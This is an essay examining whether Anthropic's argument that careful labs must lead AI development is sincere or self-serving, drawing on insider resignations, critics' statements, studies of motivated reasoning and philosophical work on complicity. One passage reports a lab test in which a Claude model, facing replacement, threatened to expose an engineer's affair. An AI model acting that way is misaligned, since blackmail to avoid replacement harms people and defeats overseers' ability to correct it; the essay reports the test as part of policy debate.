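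In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the research group's chief AI scientist, says that Anthropic has focused since its first safety policy on possible future catastrophes and too little on harm from current models. She calls its reputation a "veneer of safety" that it has used to market itself. Criminals have used Claude in fraud schemes and in attempts to write malware. A lab that defines safety as preventing catastrophes can rank first by that measure while doing no better than others at preventing fraud. Khlaaf's institute also has a stake, since it would gain attention if the debate moved to present harms.

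The comparison may still be accurate, in which case customers ought to hear it. Mowshowitz, who is often harsh about Anthropic, credits it with bold stands that required substantial sacrifice and with a relatively strong safety culture, though he still considers that culture inadequate. He thinks a company can be the best available and still not be good enough. Anthropic's claim helps a customer choose between labs, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether any lab should be doing this work. Amodei's warnings might reassure a customer, but Karpf would take them just seriously enough to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power.

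Amodei also keeps asking for laws that would force rivals to adopt safeguards like Anthropic's. Those laws would remove much of what sets Anthropic apart. A company whose warnings were mainly meant to make it look better than its competitors would have little reason to want that, unless the laws helped it in some other way.

### Rules that incumbents can bear

Critics think safety rules would favor large AI labs over their competitors. A safety test costs roughly the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so a compulsory test would burden small firms most. Developers who publish their models for anyone to download can't withdraw a copy or monitor how people use it, so a rule requiring either would effectively ban publishing models this way. Legislators would normally resist such rules, but they may accept them for a technology they believe could cause a catastrophe.

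In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the Trump administration's AI "czar", accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture and blamed it for state regulation that was hurting start-ups. He also accused the company of producing "woke AI". 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* describes Sacks's attacks as the unstated reason for Anthropic's long reply.

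Amodei (2025) gave that reply in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. SB 53, the California transparency law that Anthropic had supported, exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million, and Amodei said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that Anthropic's tens of thousands of start-up customers are among its most important, so "damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us". He preferred a single federal standard, and had backed the California law only because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

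On SB 53, his argument is the stronger one. Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $7 billion a year, fourteen times the law's threshold, so it had supported a law that applied to itself and exempted nearly every start-up. His point about customers is weaker. The start-ups that buy Claude are mostly not the ones that would train a competing model, and a lab could want its customers to succeed and its potential competitors to fail. The exemption also doesn't help a large company that gives its models away.

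His answer also covers only a disclosure law. By 2026 he was asking for mandatory testing and a government power to block releases, which would cost developers much more. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic cannot afford for AI to stop being an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Judging that argument requires knowing whom a given rule exempts and what it costs everyone else, which may differ from one bill to the next.

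Sacks complains that Anthropic wants too much regulation, but safety campaigners complain that it wants too little. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused to back an earlier California safety bill until legislators had removed key provisions. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thinks a federal bill the company drafted reads as if its business interests won out. Both complaints could be right if the company wants stricter rules for others than for itself, but then critics should be able to point to the clause that does this, and the exemption in SB 53 does the opposite.

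The politics don't fit a simple account of regulatory capture either, because capture requires a government that wants to regulate. President Trump has called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, and Sacks, now co-chair of Trump's council of science advisers, blames calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks is a venture capitalist, and his industry generally does better when young companies face fewer rules.

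Anthropic tries to alarm lawmakers. In one of its tests, a Claude model in a fictional office threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment team saying that the point of the test was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results that were "visceral enough to land with people". A lab that sincerely believed in the danger would want such a demonstration, and so would one that wanted favorable rules. Either way, lawmakers should know that the result was chosen partly for its effect on them.

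Calls for a collective slowdown are hard to interpret for the same reason. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a worldwide system for temporarily suspending frontier development, on condition that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reported that the condition was widely seen as nearly impossible to meet any time soon. A cynic would say Anthropic gets credit for an offer it will never have to honor, but the condition follows directly from the company's argument against pausing alone, so an honest lab would have attached it too. Albergotti (2026) suggests another motive in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, arguing that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. If so, a slowdown that everyone joined would save the leading labs a lot of money and keep them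 in the lead.

### A moral reason to back the company

The fourth benefit is the hardest to measure and may be the largest. The leadership claim gives engineers who believe that AI might kill everyone the reason they need to help build it. It does much the same for investors with qualms and customers who have to justify a contract. Amodei's own account of the race to the top implies that safety helps Anthropic hire, because it describes candidates choosing the company for its responsible practices.

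Anthropic's founders and employees have a strong financial reason to find the moral argument for staying convincing. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts each co-founder's stake at more than $20 billion after the company's stock market debut in November 2026. It estimates that the company's 5,300 employees hold $232 billion between them, an average of about $44 million each, though individual holdings must vary widely. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that stakes of this size could influence how staff approach decisions about safety.

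In a September *Saturday Night Live* sketch, an actor playing Amodei announced that the major AI companies all agreed: "We do not condone what we are doing." Huamani reports that another line from the sketch, "I urge you to urge me to stop", appeared on a protest sign outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing. The joke is a fair summary of the moral cover charge, in which a lab disapproves of its own work instead of doing anything about it.

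Anthropic can point to some steps it has taken to limit financial self-interest. It is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. Its co-founders say they will donate 80% of their equity, and the company has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. However, the founders' promise is voluntary, and giving away the proceeds of a dangerous product does not make the product less dangerous.

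A better reply is that staff who joined for a moral reason can hold the company to it. If Anthropic had hired only people who wanted to be rich, nobody would have resigned as Coxon did. That resignation was widely reported and led within days to an essay from the chief executive. Recruiting on safety gives the company an advantage, but it also brings in people who may resign publicly if they stop believing the company's case. How much this restrains Anthropic depends on how many of them would leave, and the share price now gives them a good reason to stay.

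### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, brought these complaints together in the three-sentence *MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI, which by the company's own warnings "could concentrate power and escape human control". It also accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". It ends by saying that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and calling on people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

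The Statement's organizers chose its date deliberately, and a preamble says that they published it in light of Anthropic's share offering. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted over 1,000 signatories by 24 November. They also report that the offering raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, a record. By the end of the first day's trading, the company was worth $1.75 trillion. If the Statement deterred any investors, there were too few of them to have a noticeable effect.

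The signatories are an unusual mix. They include Soares and Tegmark, who both think superintelligence could end humanity, and Guillaume Verdon, who as "Beff Jezos" founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts freely available models, also signed, as did the AI ethicist Rumman Chowdhury, the leaders of the campaign group PauseAI, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics.

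In *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, explained the alliance by saying that the signatories disagree on almost everything but all see the danger of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". The Statement's wording also makes it easier for them to sign together. It says only that Anthropic calls recursive self-improvement dangerous and builds it anyway, without itself endorsing the warning. Signatories can therefore object to the company as reckless if they believe the warning, or as dishonest if they think it is nonsense. The Statement also proposes no remedy, since any proposal would have immediately split those who want a pause from the accelerationists.

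The Statement is therefore good evidence of broad distrust of Anthropic, but not of what Anthropic has done wrong. Hendrycks's phrase also fits poorly with the text he was promoting, because "safety branding" suggests a pose, while a company that has *convinced itself* is sincere. The word "quietly" is unfair too, since Anthropic published its rewritten safety policy in February 2026 and Karnofsky publicly defended the changes at length.

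The preamble says that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but singles out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". This is a reasonable complaint about branding, but it creates a bad incentive, because a lab that raced just as hard and never mentioned the danger would escape this criticism.

Some signatories have interests of their own. Wolf's company benefits when open models do well, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, now runs another AI company. The Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute are advocacy groups, and the largest share offering in history gave them an excellent opportunity for publicity. These interests don't show that the signatories are wrong, just as Anthropic's interests don't show that Anthropic is wrong.

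Amodei addressed the same doubts at the Nasdaq on the day of the listing, though the remarks that Huamani and NPR report do not mention the Statement. He said Anthropic would pace the training and release of its models for "as long as is necessary" to be confident they were safe and would stay under human control, and that it would not bend to business or political pressure. He thought the money put the company in a stronger position to do the right thing. He may be right, but the listing also allowed public shareholders to punish him for keeping his promise.

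### A warning can be both profitable and true

A lab can profit from warning that AI is dangerous and still be right, just as a roofer can profit from finding a real leak. One way to check the warning is to ask people who don't sell AI. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10% or more, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Researchers can all be wrong together, and academics may also gain from the importance of their subject, but most of those surveyed had no AI products to sell.

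Making money from AI doesn't show whether a lab's warnings are sincere. The charge that the warnings are moral cover is true only if the belief in danger makes no difference to what the company does. To support it, critics have to find cases where the company chose the more profitable option and a sincere fear of catastrophe would have led it to choose differently. When both motives are reasons to build the next model, Anthropic's decision to build it isn't evidence either way, because an honest lab and a cynical one would both do so.

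## The case that the belief is sincere but biased by the wish to lead

Someone can be truly afraid of AI and still, through motivated reasoning, overrate the reasons for being the one who builds it. On this view, Anthropic can be both honest and self-serving, because its staff mean what they say but their wish to lead affects how they judge the evidence.

The fullest statement of this view is the open letter that Zarkesh wrote to his former colleagues in November 2026, about three months after he quit. He had led an internal research infrastructure team and left partly because he "no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed". He assumes his colleagues are sincere. But some critics regard the warnings as moral cover, so this section first looks at what other insiders have said.

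### The fear inside the labs

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, prompting the company to defend its safeguards. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival will act as responsibly as they will. Although he was attacking the company, Coxon described its researchers as sincerely believing that it must lead.

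*‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon also denied the warnings were a "marketing stunt". He had little reason to promote Anthropic. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI. Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI* reports his claim that executives and senior researchers are measured in public and express sharper fear in private. If they were using fear to sell AI, they would express more of it in public than in private. Only people inside the labs can check his claim, but two of them soon supported his main point in public.

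Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* quotes the rest of the post, in which Hubinger said he believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". The post seems unlikely to have been publicity, because Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that the warning might complicate the sale.

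Posting in a personal capacity, Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. He said developers carry on both because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible companies. Because he cites both motives, his account is hard to fit into either the honest or the cynical explanation.

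The fear extends beyond Anthropic. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, so Coxon's low opinion of OpenAI's staff cannot apply to all of them.

*Mikhail Samin's Shortform* argues that Anthropic's part in the race makes everyone more likely to die. A commenter replied that whether the company's capabilities work helps humanity survive is a separate question from whether its people care about survival, and strongly believed that they do care. The commenter asked why they would want an extra dollar if misaligned AI kills them too. This is a good argument against cynicism, but it does little to rule out bias, because people who badly want to survive can still misjudge which course makes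 survival likely.

Anthropic's staff say AI is terribly dangerous, even though they have a financial reason to think it safer than it is. If their interests do bias them, the bias is more likely to affect their judgment of the later premises of the leadership claim, which concern how careless the rivals are, how careful Anthropic is, and how much good it does by staying in front.

Newport instead blames the distortion on a Silicon Valley ideology of technological salvation. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop amplifying the most dangerous kind of agent with almost no effect on projected revenue. Ideology may well play a part, but his claim about revenue is hard to reconcile with Tegmark's report that Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement to investors as a competitive advantage.

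### How altruism becomes a reason to lead

Zarkesh starts with the belief that brought him to the company, that the world would be better off if people who understood the risks of AGI were the ones developing it. He thinks this belief was sincere. If Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, he writes, there is "a strong altruistic case for keeping Anthropic ahead". A researcher who would be ashamed to race for money can then justify racing as a way to help humanity.

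Once the lead itself counts as a benefit to the world, any safety measure that slows the lab down or drives away customers has to be worth the risk of losing that lead. Zarkesh was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for decisions that might let Anthropic fall behind.

Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's leaders think a catastrophe is ten percentage points likelier if a rival leads than if they do. A safety measure that lowers their chance of leading by five points adds half a point of risk, so it is worth adopting only if it removes more than that. If they thought the difference was only two points, the measure would need to remove just over a tenth of a point. The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends almost entirely on how much worse the rivals are, which is a matter of opinion in which the leaders have a great deal at stake.

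Anthropic pushes the frontier mainly because it doesn't trust others to lead, so thinking better of its rivals weakens its case for speed. In the letter, Zarkesh worries that this creates an "institutional incentive" to take a pessimistic view of competitors' intentions, especially those of Altman and OpenAI. That incentive makes it easy to read a rival's safety measure as a competitive maneuver, and the reading will often be partly right. Zarkesh admits that any method of pacing would help some labs more than others, and that OpenAI may have proposed one that suits it. Every method will face reasonable objections, and he thinks Anthropic may struggle to tell which of its objections are really about competition.

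Three months earlier, Coxon had similarly told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help justify pushing ahead. Coxon and Zarkesh left within weeks of each other and may have shared friends or ideas, so their accounts are not fully independent. Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors but worried that it might later, whereas Zarkesh thinks it has already begun to. He cites the end of Anthropic's promise to pause alone under certain conditions, and its handling of zero data retention, an arrangement under which the company keeps no record of a business customer's use. Anthropic had decided to drop the arrangement and then changed its mind, in his view because of competitive pressure.

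The incentive is personal as well as institutional. Zarkesh writes that people whose identity is rooted in altruism find it "extraordinarily uncomfortable" to consider that their work may be harmful. He had been proud of his work, but he found that possibility harder to dismiss as he saw competitors come to share Anthropic's concerns. He says he did not appreciate how much his reasoning had been motivated until he had left Anthropic and talked with hundreds of people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports that he now calls his old attitude to Altman "far too cynical".

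Colleagues who share a bias cannot easily correct it in one another. The Chinese technology site IT Home reports that Zarkesh used to describe Anthropic's culture as a "hive mind". *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), Slashdot's summary of a Washington Post account, suggests how such a culture could form. It says Amodei leads his staff through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks that employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests", and that these have established "a constellation of beliefs". Many good organizations have a chief executive who explains himself at length, but if Amodei is wrong about OpenAI, many of his staff are likely to be wrong in the same way.

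The letter also praises Amodei and Anthropic. Zarkesh is confident that Amodei is "driven by an immense care for the world" and that Anthropic selects altruistic people. He credits the company with valuable alignment research, precedents for safety and transparency, work with politicians on regulation, and extensive public education about the risks. He also lists recent sacrifices that Anthropic made alone: it let in outside evaluators, delayed its next large training run, and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. 新智元's *顶尖工程师闪辞* (2026), a Chinese report on the letter, adds that he admires Amodei's foresight, since Anthropic warned of faster progress, alignment failures and AI-assisted cyberattacks, and all three have happened. He does not ask Anthropic to close. He thinks it can now do a great deal of good, and that justifying its existence no longer requires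 a low opinion of everyone else.

Those sacrifices are a problem for his argument, because even if the bar for risking the lead is very high, Anthropic met it several times in one autumn. He probably means that the bar is too high but can still be met, in which case the dispute is about degree and has to be settled with specific cases. The two policy changes he cites are real, but he does not show that a less biased company would have decided either of them differently. *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to comment. Its headline attributes the exclusive version of the claim to Anthropic, which Zarkesh does not do.

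Some of the pessimism about OpenAI may also have nothing to do with the wish to lead. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and formed their opinion of it before Anthropic existed to benefit from that opinion. What they saw there may have justified it. They may also have been angry, since a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima says that their reasons for leaving included personal wounds over power and credit. The same report says that Anthropic's brand strategy, as it is known internally, is to present the company as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, which gives its marketing department a separate reason to want those rivals to look bad.

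### Experiments on self-serving belief

Testimony cannot settle whether people sincerely fool themselves in this way or just say what is convenient. Economists have found a way to separate the two by varying when people learn of their incentive. A liar can slant an answer even after learning of the incentive late, but an incentive can bias a sincere judgment only if the person knows about it while weighing the evidence.

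Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer used this method in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave pairs of students the case file from a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from a driver. One student played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and they bargained over a scaled-down amount of real money. If they failed to agree, a real judge's award applied and both paid legal costs. Before bargaining, each student privately guessed the judge's award, with a bonus for accuracy.

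When students learned their role before reading the file, plaintiffs' guesses exceeded defendants' by about $18,500, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned it afterwards, the gap was about $7,000 and only 6% failed. Everyone had the same file, but knowing their side while reading it changed what they concluded from it, even though they were paid to guess correctly and the disagreement cost them money.

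Uri Gneezy, Silvia Saccardo, Marta Serra-Garcia and Roel van Veldhuizen applied the same idea to advice in *Bribing the Self* (2020). Advisers recommended one of two investments to a client and earned a commission if they recommended a particular one. Those who learned of the commission before evaluating the investments recommended that one much more often than those who learned of it afterwards. Both groups were offered the same commission, but advisers who had already formed an opinion would have had to give advice they knew to be worse to earn it, and many were unwilling. Learning of the commission early could therefore bias even advisers who would not knowingly give bad advice.

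A researcher who joins Anthropic resembles the students who learned their role first, because she accepts a salary, shares and a mission before spending years reading about how OpenAI behaves.

A lab also has to persuade recruits, customers and legislators that it is the careful one. *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), by Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele, reports two experiments, with 688 participants in total, on how having to persuade others affects a person's beliefs. After participants took a difficult cognitive test, the experimenters told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Before meeting anyone they needed to convince, these participants privately rated their own performance, and they were more overconfident than the others. The experimenters also raised or lowered some participants' confidence with noisy feedback,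 and found that higher confidence made people more persuasive. Since believing a pitch helps a person sell it, there is good reason to expect founders to believe their own.

The effect also appears outside the laboratory. With Egon Tripodi, Schwardmann and van der Weele studied international debating competitions, where organizers assign each team its side at random. In *Self-Persuasion* (2022), they report that debaters came to find their assigned position more convincing and shifted their factual beliefs towards it. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of hearing the other side and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger. The last result bears on the commenter's question about the extra dollar, because it shows that a strong reason to get the answer right does not reliably remove the bias.

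Psychologists have proposed another mechanism, moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad. A lab might publish a safety policy and then feel entitled to race. In 2015 Irene Blanken, Niels van de Ven and Marcel Zeelenberg combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. If that figure is right, a randomly chosen person who has just done a good deed will behave worse than one who has not about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

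The theory of moral licensing may be wrong. Blanken and colleagues themselves found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones, which suggests that journals had favored positive results. In 2019, Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott reanalyzed the literature with two statistical corrections for this problem. One reduced the effect to 0.18 and the other to −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Moral licensing is therefore a weak basis for any charge against Anthropic. Zarkesh's argument doesn't depend on it, since he describes people who race because they think racing is good, not because they feel they have earned a lapse.

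### From individuals to companies

Most of these experiments lasted about an hour and involved students and small sums of money. Anthropic's employees have had years to think, and many hold shares worth millions of dollars. The larger stakes could strengthen the bias or make people more careful, and the debating study offers only mild evidence about which is more likely. The motives also differ, because the experimenters offered money or a chance to win, while Zarkesh describes people protecting their image of themselves as altruists. None of the experiments tested whether people with that motive exaggerate a rival's recklessness.

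Unlike a student with a case file, a company can appoint someone to argue the other side, bring in outsiders, or give a board power over the decision. It can also make matters worse by hiring people who already agree with it and paying them in shares. *Groupthink* (2013), by the economist Roland Bénabou, models how denial spreads through an organization. If my colleagues' refusal to face bad news makes my own prospects worse, the truth becomes more painful for me, and I have more reason to avoid it too. If his model is right, denial should be most contagious where mistakes are most harmful to everyone involved, which is a reason to worry about AI labs.

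There is little direct evidence on companies. In *License to Ill* (2013), Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong studied 49 large American corporations and found that those with a better record of social responsibility tended to behave less responsibly afterwards, especially where the chief executive made a show of being moral. The sample is small, and other differences between the firms could explain the pattern.

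So the experiments apply best to particular people who must judge a rival or their own work, such as a founder deciding whether to trust Altman. They are much weaker evidence about what Anthropic as a whole will do, which also depends on who can overrule whom. They make Zarkesh's account plausible, but they cannot show how far Anthropic's opinion of OpenAI is from the truth.

### Anyone can be accused of bias

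Anthropic's defenders could fairly reply that this charge applies to everyone who discusses AI, so an interest in the answer shouldn't disqualify a speaker. Zarkesh gave up a job most people in his field would envy, and he has a motive to believe he was right to leave. He changed his mind about OpenAI while talking with people at other labs, and people tend to like those who are kind to them. Academics who say AI is harmless may have built their careers on saying so.

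A biased belief can also be true. A man who wants his neighbor to be guilty may still have seen him commit the crime. Even if motivated reasoning is common among Anthropic's staff, OpenAI could still be reckless. The argument that a unilateral pause would let the least careful developers set the pace is public, and anyone can examine it without considering its proponents' financial interests.

Other parts of the leadership claim are harder for outsiders to examine. Anthropic's opinion that it is more careful than its rivals draws on private knowledge and many small judgments about people, so outsiders have to take some of it on trust. A known bias should count here, because it gives readers a reason to discount the opinion and ask for better evidence, as they would with a surgeon's estimate of his own success rate. They should treat a departing employee's impressions the same way.

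The charge of bias is also useful only if evidence could count against it. None could if critics treat Anthropic's distrust of OpenAI as proof of bias and dismiss any friendly gesture towards OpenAI as public relations. Researchers could test the charge by asking staff at several labs to rate safety policies with the company names removed, and then again with the names restored. They could also ask recruits to rate how careful each lab is, once before they accept a job and again a year later. A change of mind alone would not show bias, because recruits learn real facts in a year. But if the staff of every lab came to think their own employer was the most careful, most of them would have to be wrong.

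Later work on the lawsuit by Babcock, Loewenstein and their colleagues suggests that listing the weaknesses of one's own case might help. When participants were asked to do this before bargaining, failures to settle fell from 35% to 4%. Explaining the bias to participants did no good, because they expected it in their opponent and not in themselves. Anthropic already promises a report whenever it goes ahead in a high-risk situation partly because of what its rivals are doing. It could require that report to include the best case that those rivals are more careful than Anthropic thinks.

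## Whether a worse rival would justify building at all

Even if Anthropic's rivals are as reckless as it fears and will build powerful AI whatever it does, some critics would deny that this entitles Anthropic to build it too. In their view, a company that helps create a danger is responsible for its own part in it, and a worse company's conduct is no excuse.

Philosophers debated the defense "if I don't do it, someone worse will" long before anyone founded an AI lab, mostly in relation to weapons research and officials who kept their posts under Hitler. These cases are useful because the people in them gave the same reason that AI labs now give. The comparison is not a comment on the character of AI companies, which want to cure diseases and do not want a catastrophe.

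### The chemist's job offer

The best-known case comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams, in *A critique of utilitarianism* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor and he can't find a job, so his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical weapons, which George opposes. The older man replies that he isn't keen on the weapons either, but the laboratory won't disappear if George refuses. The post will go to another young chemist, who has no such scruples and will probably push the research harder.

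Utilitarians judge an act only by how well things turn out for everyone, so they think George should obviously accept. His family gains, and the weapons arrive more slowly. Williams doubts this, objecting that utilitarianism leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. He connects that idea with integrity, since a man who must drop his convictions whenever somebody else's plans make it useful has little integrity.

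Williams pairs George's case with that of Jim, a traveler who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one. Williams accepts that Jim should perhaps do it and denies only that the answer is obvious. So he doesn't think people must never do a bad thing to prevent a worse one. His cases show that someone who says "another person would have done it" still has to account for having done it.

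A careful lab differs from George in two ways. First, George would fill a vacancy, so the laboratory would have the same number of chemists whether or not he took the job. OpenAI did not close when Anthropic opened, so Anthropic added to the number of AI labs. Second, George does good only by working less hard than the other man would. Under the version of the leadership claim that requires careful labs to be ahead, he would have to become the laboratory's most productive chemist. Anthropic's defenders can answer that better work can make an AI model safer, while it only makes a nerve gas deadlier. That is true of safety research, but a lab gets ahead mainly through work that makes its models more capable.

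### Clean hands at other people's expense

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) is partly a reply to Williams. Glover sees a danger in the replacement argument, because someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer or a police torturer, and an argument that excuses the weapons chemist might excuse them too. But he is a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, so he won't reject the argument on principle.

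The principle Glover considers comes from Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave man can refuse to take part in a lie even if the lie comes to rule the world. Glover objects that someone who follows this rule when it makes matters worse keeps his own hands clean while other people suffer for it. He recalls a story from Dostoevsky in which an angel tries to pull a wicked old woman out of a lake of fire with an onion, because she once gave one to a beggar. When other sinners grab hold, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and the onion breaks.

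This reply is strong in the case of AI. If a careful lab lowers the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it saves about 80 million lives in expectation, out of roughly eight billion, without counting anyone born later. Founders who stayed out to keep a clear conscience would leave everyone else to bear that extra risk. Glover points out that we can admire a person's character and still think their decision wrong. If the lab really would lower the risk by that much, integrity alone seems too weak a reason to stay out.

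But a consequentialist must count all the consequences, and Glover lists several that the chemist ignores. One is that he could do useful research elsewhere. Taking the job would also make weapons work more respectable among colleagues who value his opinion, while refusing on principle would do a little to discredit it. If he took the job and campaigned against chemical weapons, he would look like a hypocrite and persuade fewer people. A lab that sells what it warns against has the same problem, as shown by the suspicion that its warnings are advertising.

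Glover concedes that such side effects may be slight for an obscure scientist with a large family to feed. They would be much larger for somebody as famous as Bertrand Russell, and the founders of AI labs are closer to Russell. Williams, too, thought George's choice was not public enough to set a precedent, but Musk's and Amodei's clearly were. Glover calls it a "spiral" when the number of people doing something affects how many others do it. Something similar may have happened with AI labs, since each new one has given later founders another rival to call careless. A founder who assumes that the world without his lab would otherwise be the same will overlook the labs that his own leads others to start.

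A lab also cannot excuse itself by saying it speeds up the race too little for anyone to notice. Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, yet they all go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, which is a whole lunch. By the same reasoning, a lab that shortens everyone's time for safety work by a few days is responsible for the lost days.

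### How a lesser evil grows

In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964), the philosopher Hannah Arendt examined people who had used these excuses. She wrote it after reporting on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organized the deportation of Jews to the death camps. She grants that every official in a bureaucracy is replaceable, so it is true that "somebody else could and would have" done the same. But a court tries a person, and it will ask him why he became a cog in the machine or remained one.

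Other officials said they had stayed in their jobs to prevent something worse. Arendt's objection is that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil". The Nazis introduced their anti-Jewish measures gradually, and officials accepted each one, arguing that refusing would make things worse, until nothing worse could have happened.

Her objection applies to anyone who judges each step only against a rival's next step. A lab could truthfully say every year that its new model was safer than its competitors' models, even as all of them became more dangerous. Anthropic's promise to acknowledge the absolute risk from its models is a partial safeguard, because it makes the growing danger easier to see but does not oblige the company to stop.

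Luban (2021), in *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, tests Arendt's view on two lawyers who served the Third Reich. Helmuth James von Moltke worked in military intelligence, where he tried to prevent war crimes and once argued alone against twenty-five others. Bernhard Lösener, the Interior Ministry's specialist on Jewish matters, helped draft the Nuremberg Laws and fought for clauses that reduced the number of people the laws covered. Luban concludes that Arendt's view is too stark, because both men saved a significant number of lives and neither lost his moral judgment in the way she feared.

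Luban still holds Lösener responsible. Whether or not somebody else would have drafted the laws, he writes, "it would be insane to deny causation". Lösener both wrote the laws and made them narrower, and Luban thinks neither fact cancels the other. He borrows a test from the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, who make an accomplice's blame depend on how bad the main wrong is, how freely and knowingly the accomplice contributed, how much he contributed, and how far he shared the wrongdoer's purpose. Labs that warn about AI act freely and with full knowledge of the danger, since they wrote the warnings themselves. They don't want a catastrophe, but they share their rivals' aim of building and selling powerful AI, whereas Moltke shared none of the regime's aims.

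### Five labs with the same argument

Any lab can use the replacement argument. If five labs each sincerely believe that the other four are less careful, and each concludes that it should build, then at least four are acting on a false belief, because at most one can be the most careful.

Some invented numbers illustrate what this does to the risk. Suppose a careful lab has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it reaches powerful AI first, and a careless lab has a 20% chance. Every lab in the race is equally likely to get there first. Each competitor after the first adds one percentage point to the risk, because every lab has less time for safety work. Only lab A is careful, but B, C, D and E each believe they are the careful one.

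| Labs that build | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All five | 22% |
| All except A | 23% |
| All except one careless lab | 20.5% |
| Only A | 10% |

When all five build, the average risk per lab is 18% and the four extra competitors add four points, for a total of 22%. A is right to join, because the risk would be 23% without it. B makes the same calculation but puts itself in A's place, so it also expects to lower the risk from 23% to 22%, when it actually raises it from 20.5% to 22%. B is as sincere as A and reasons just as well from what it believes, so checking its motives or its arithmetic won't reveal its mistake.

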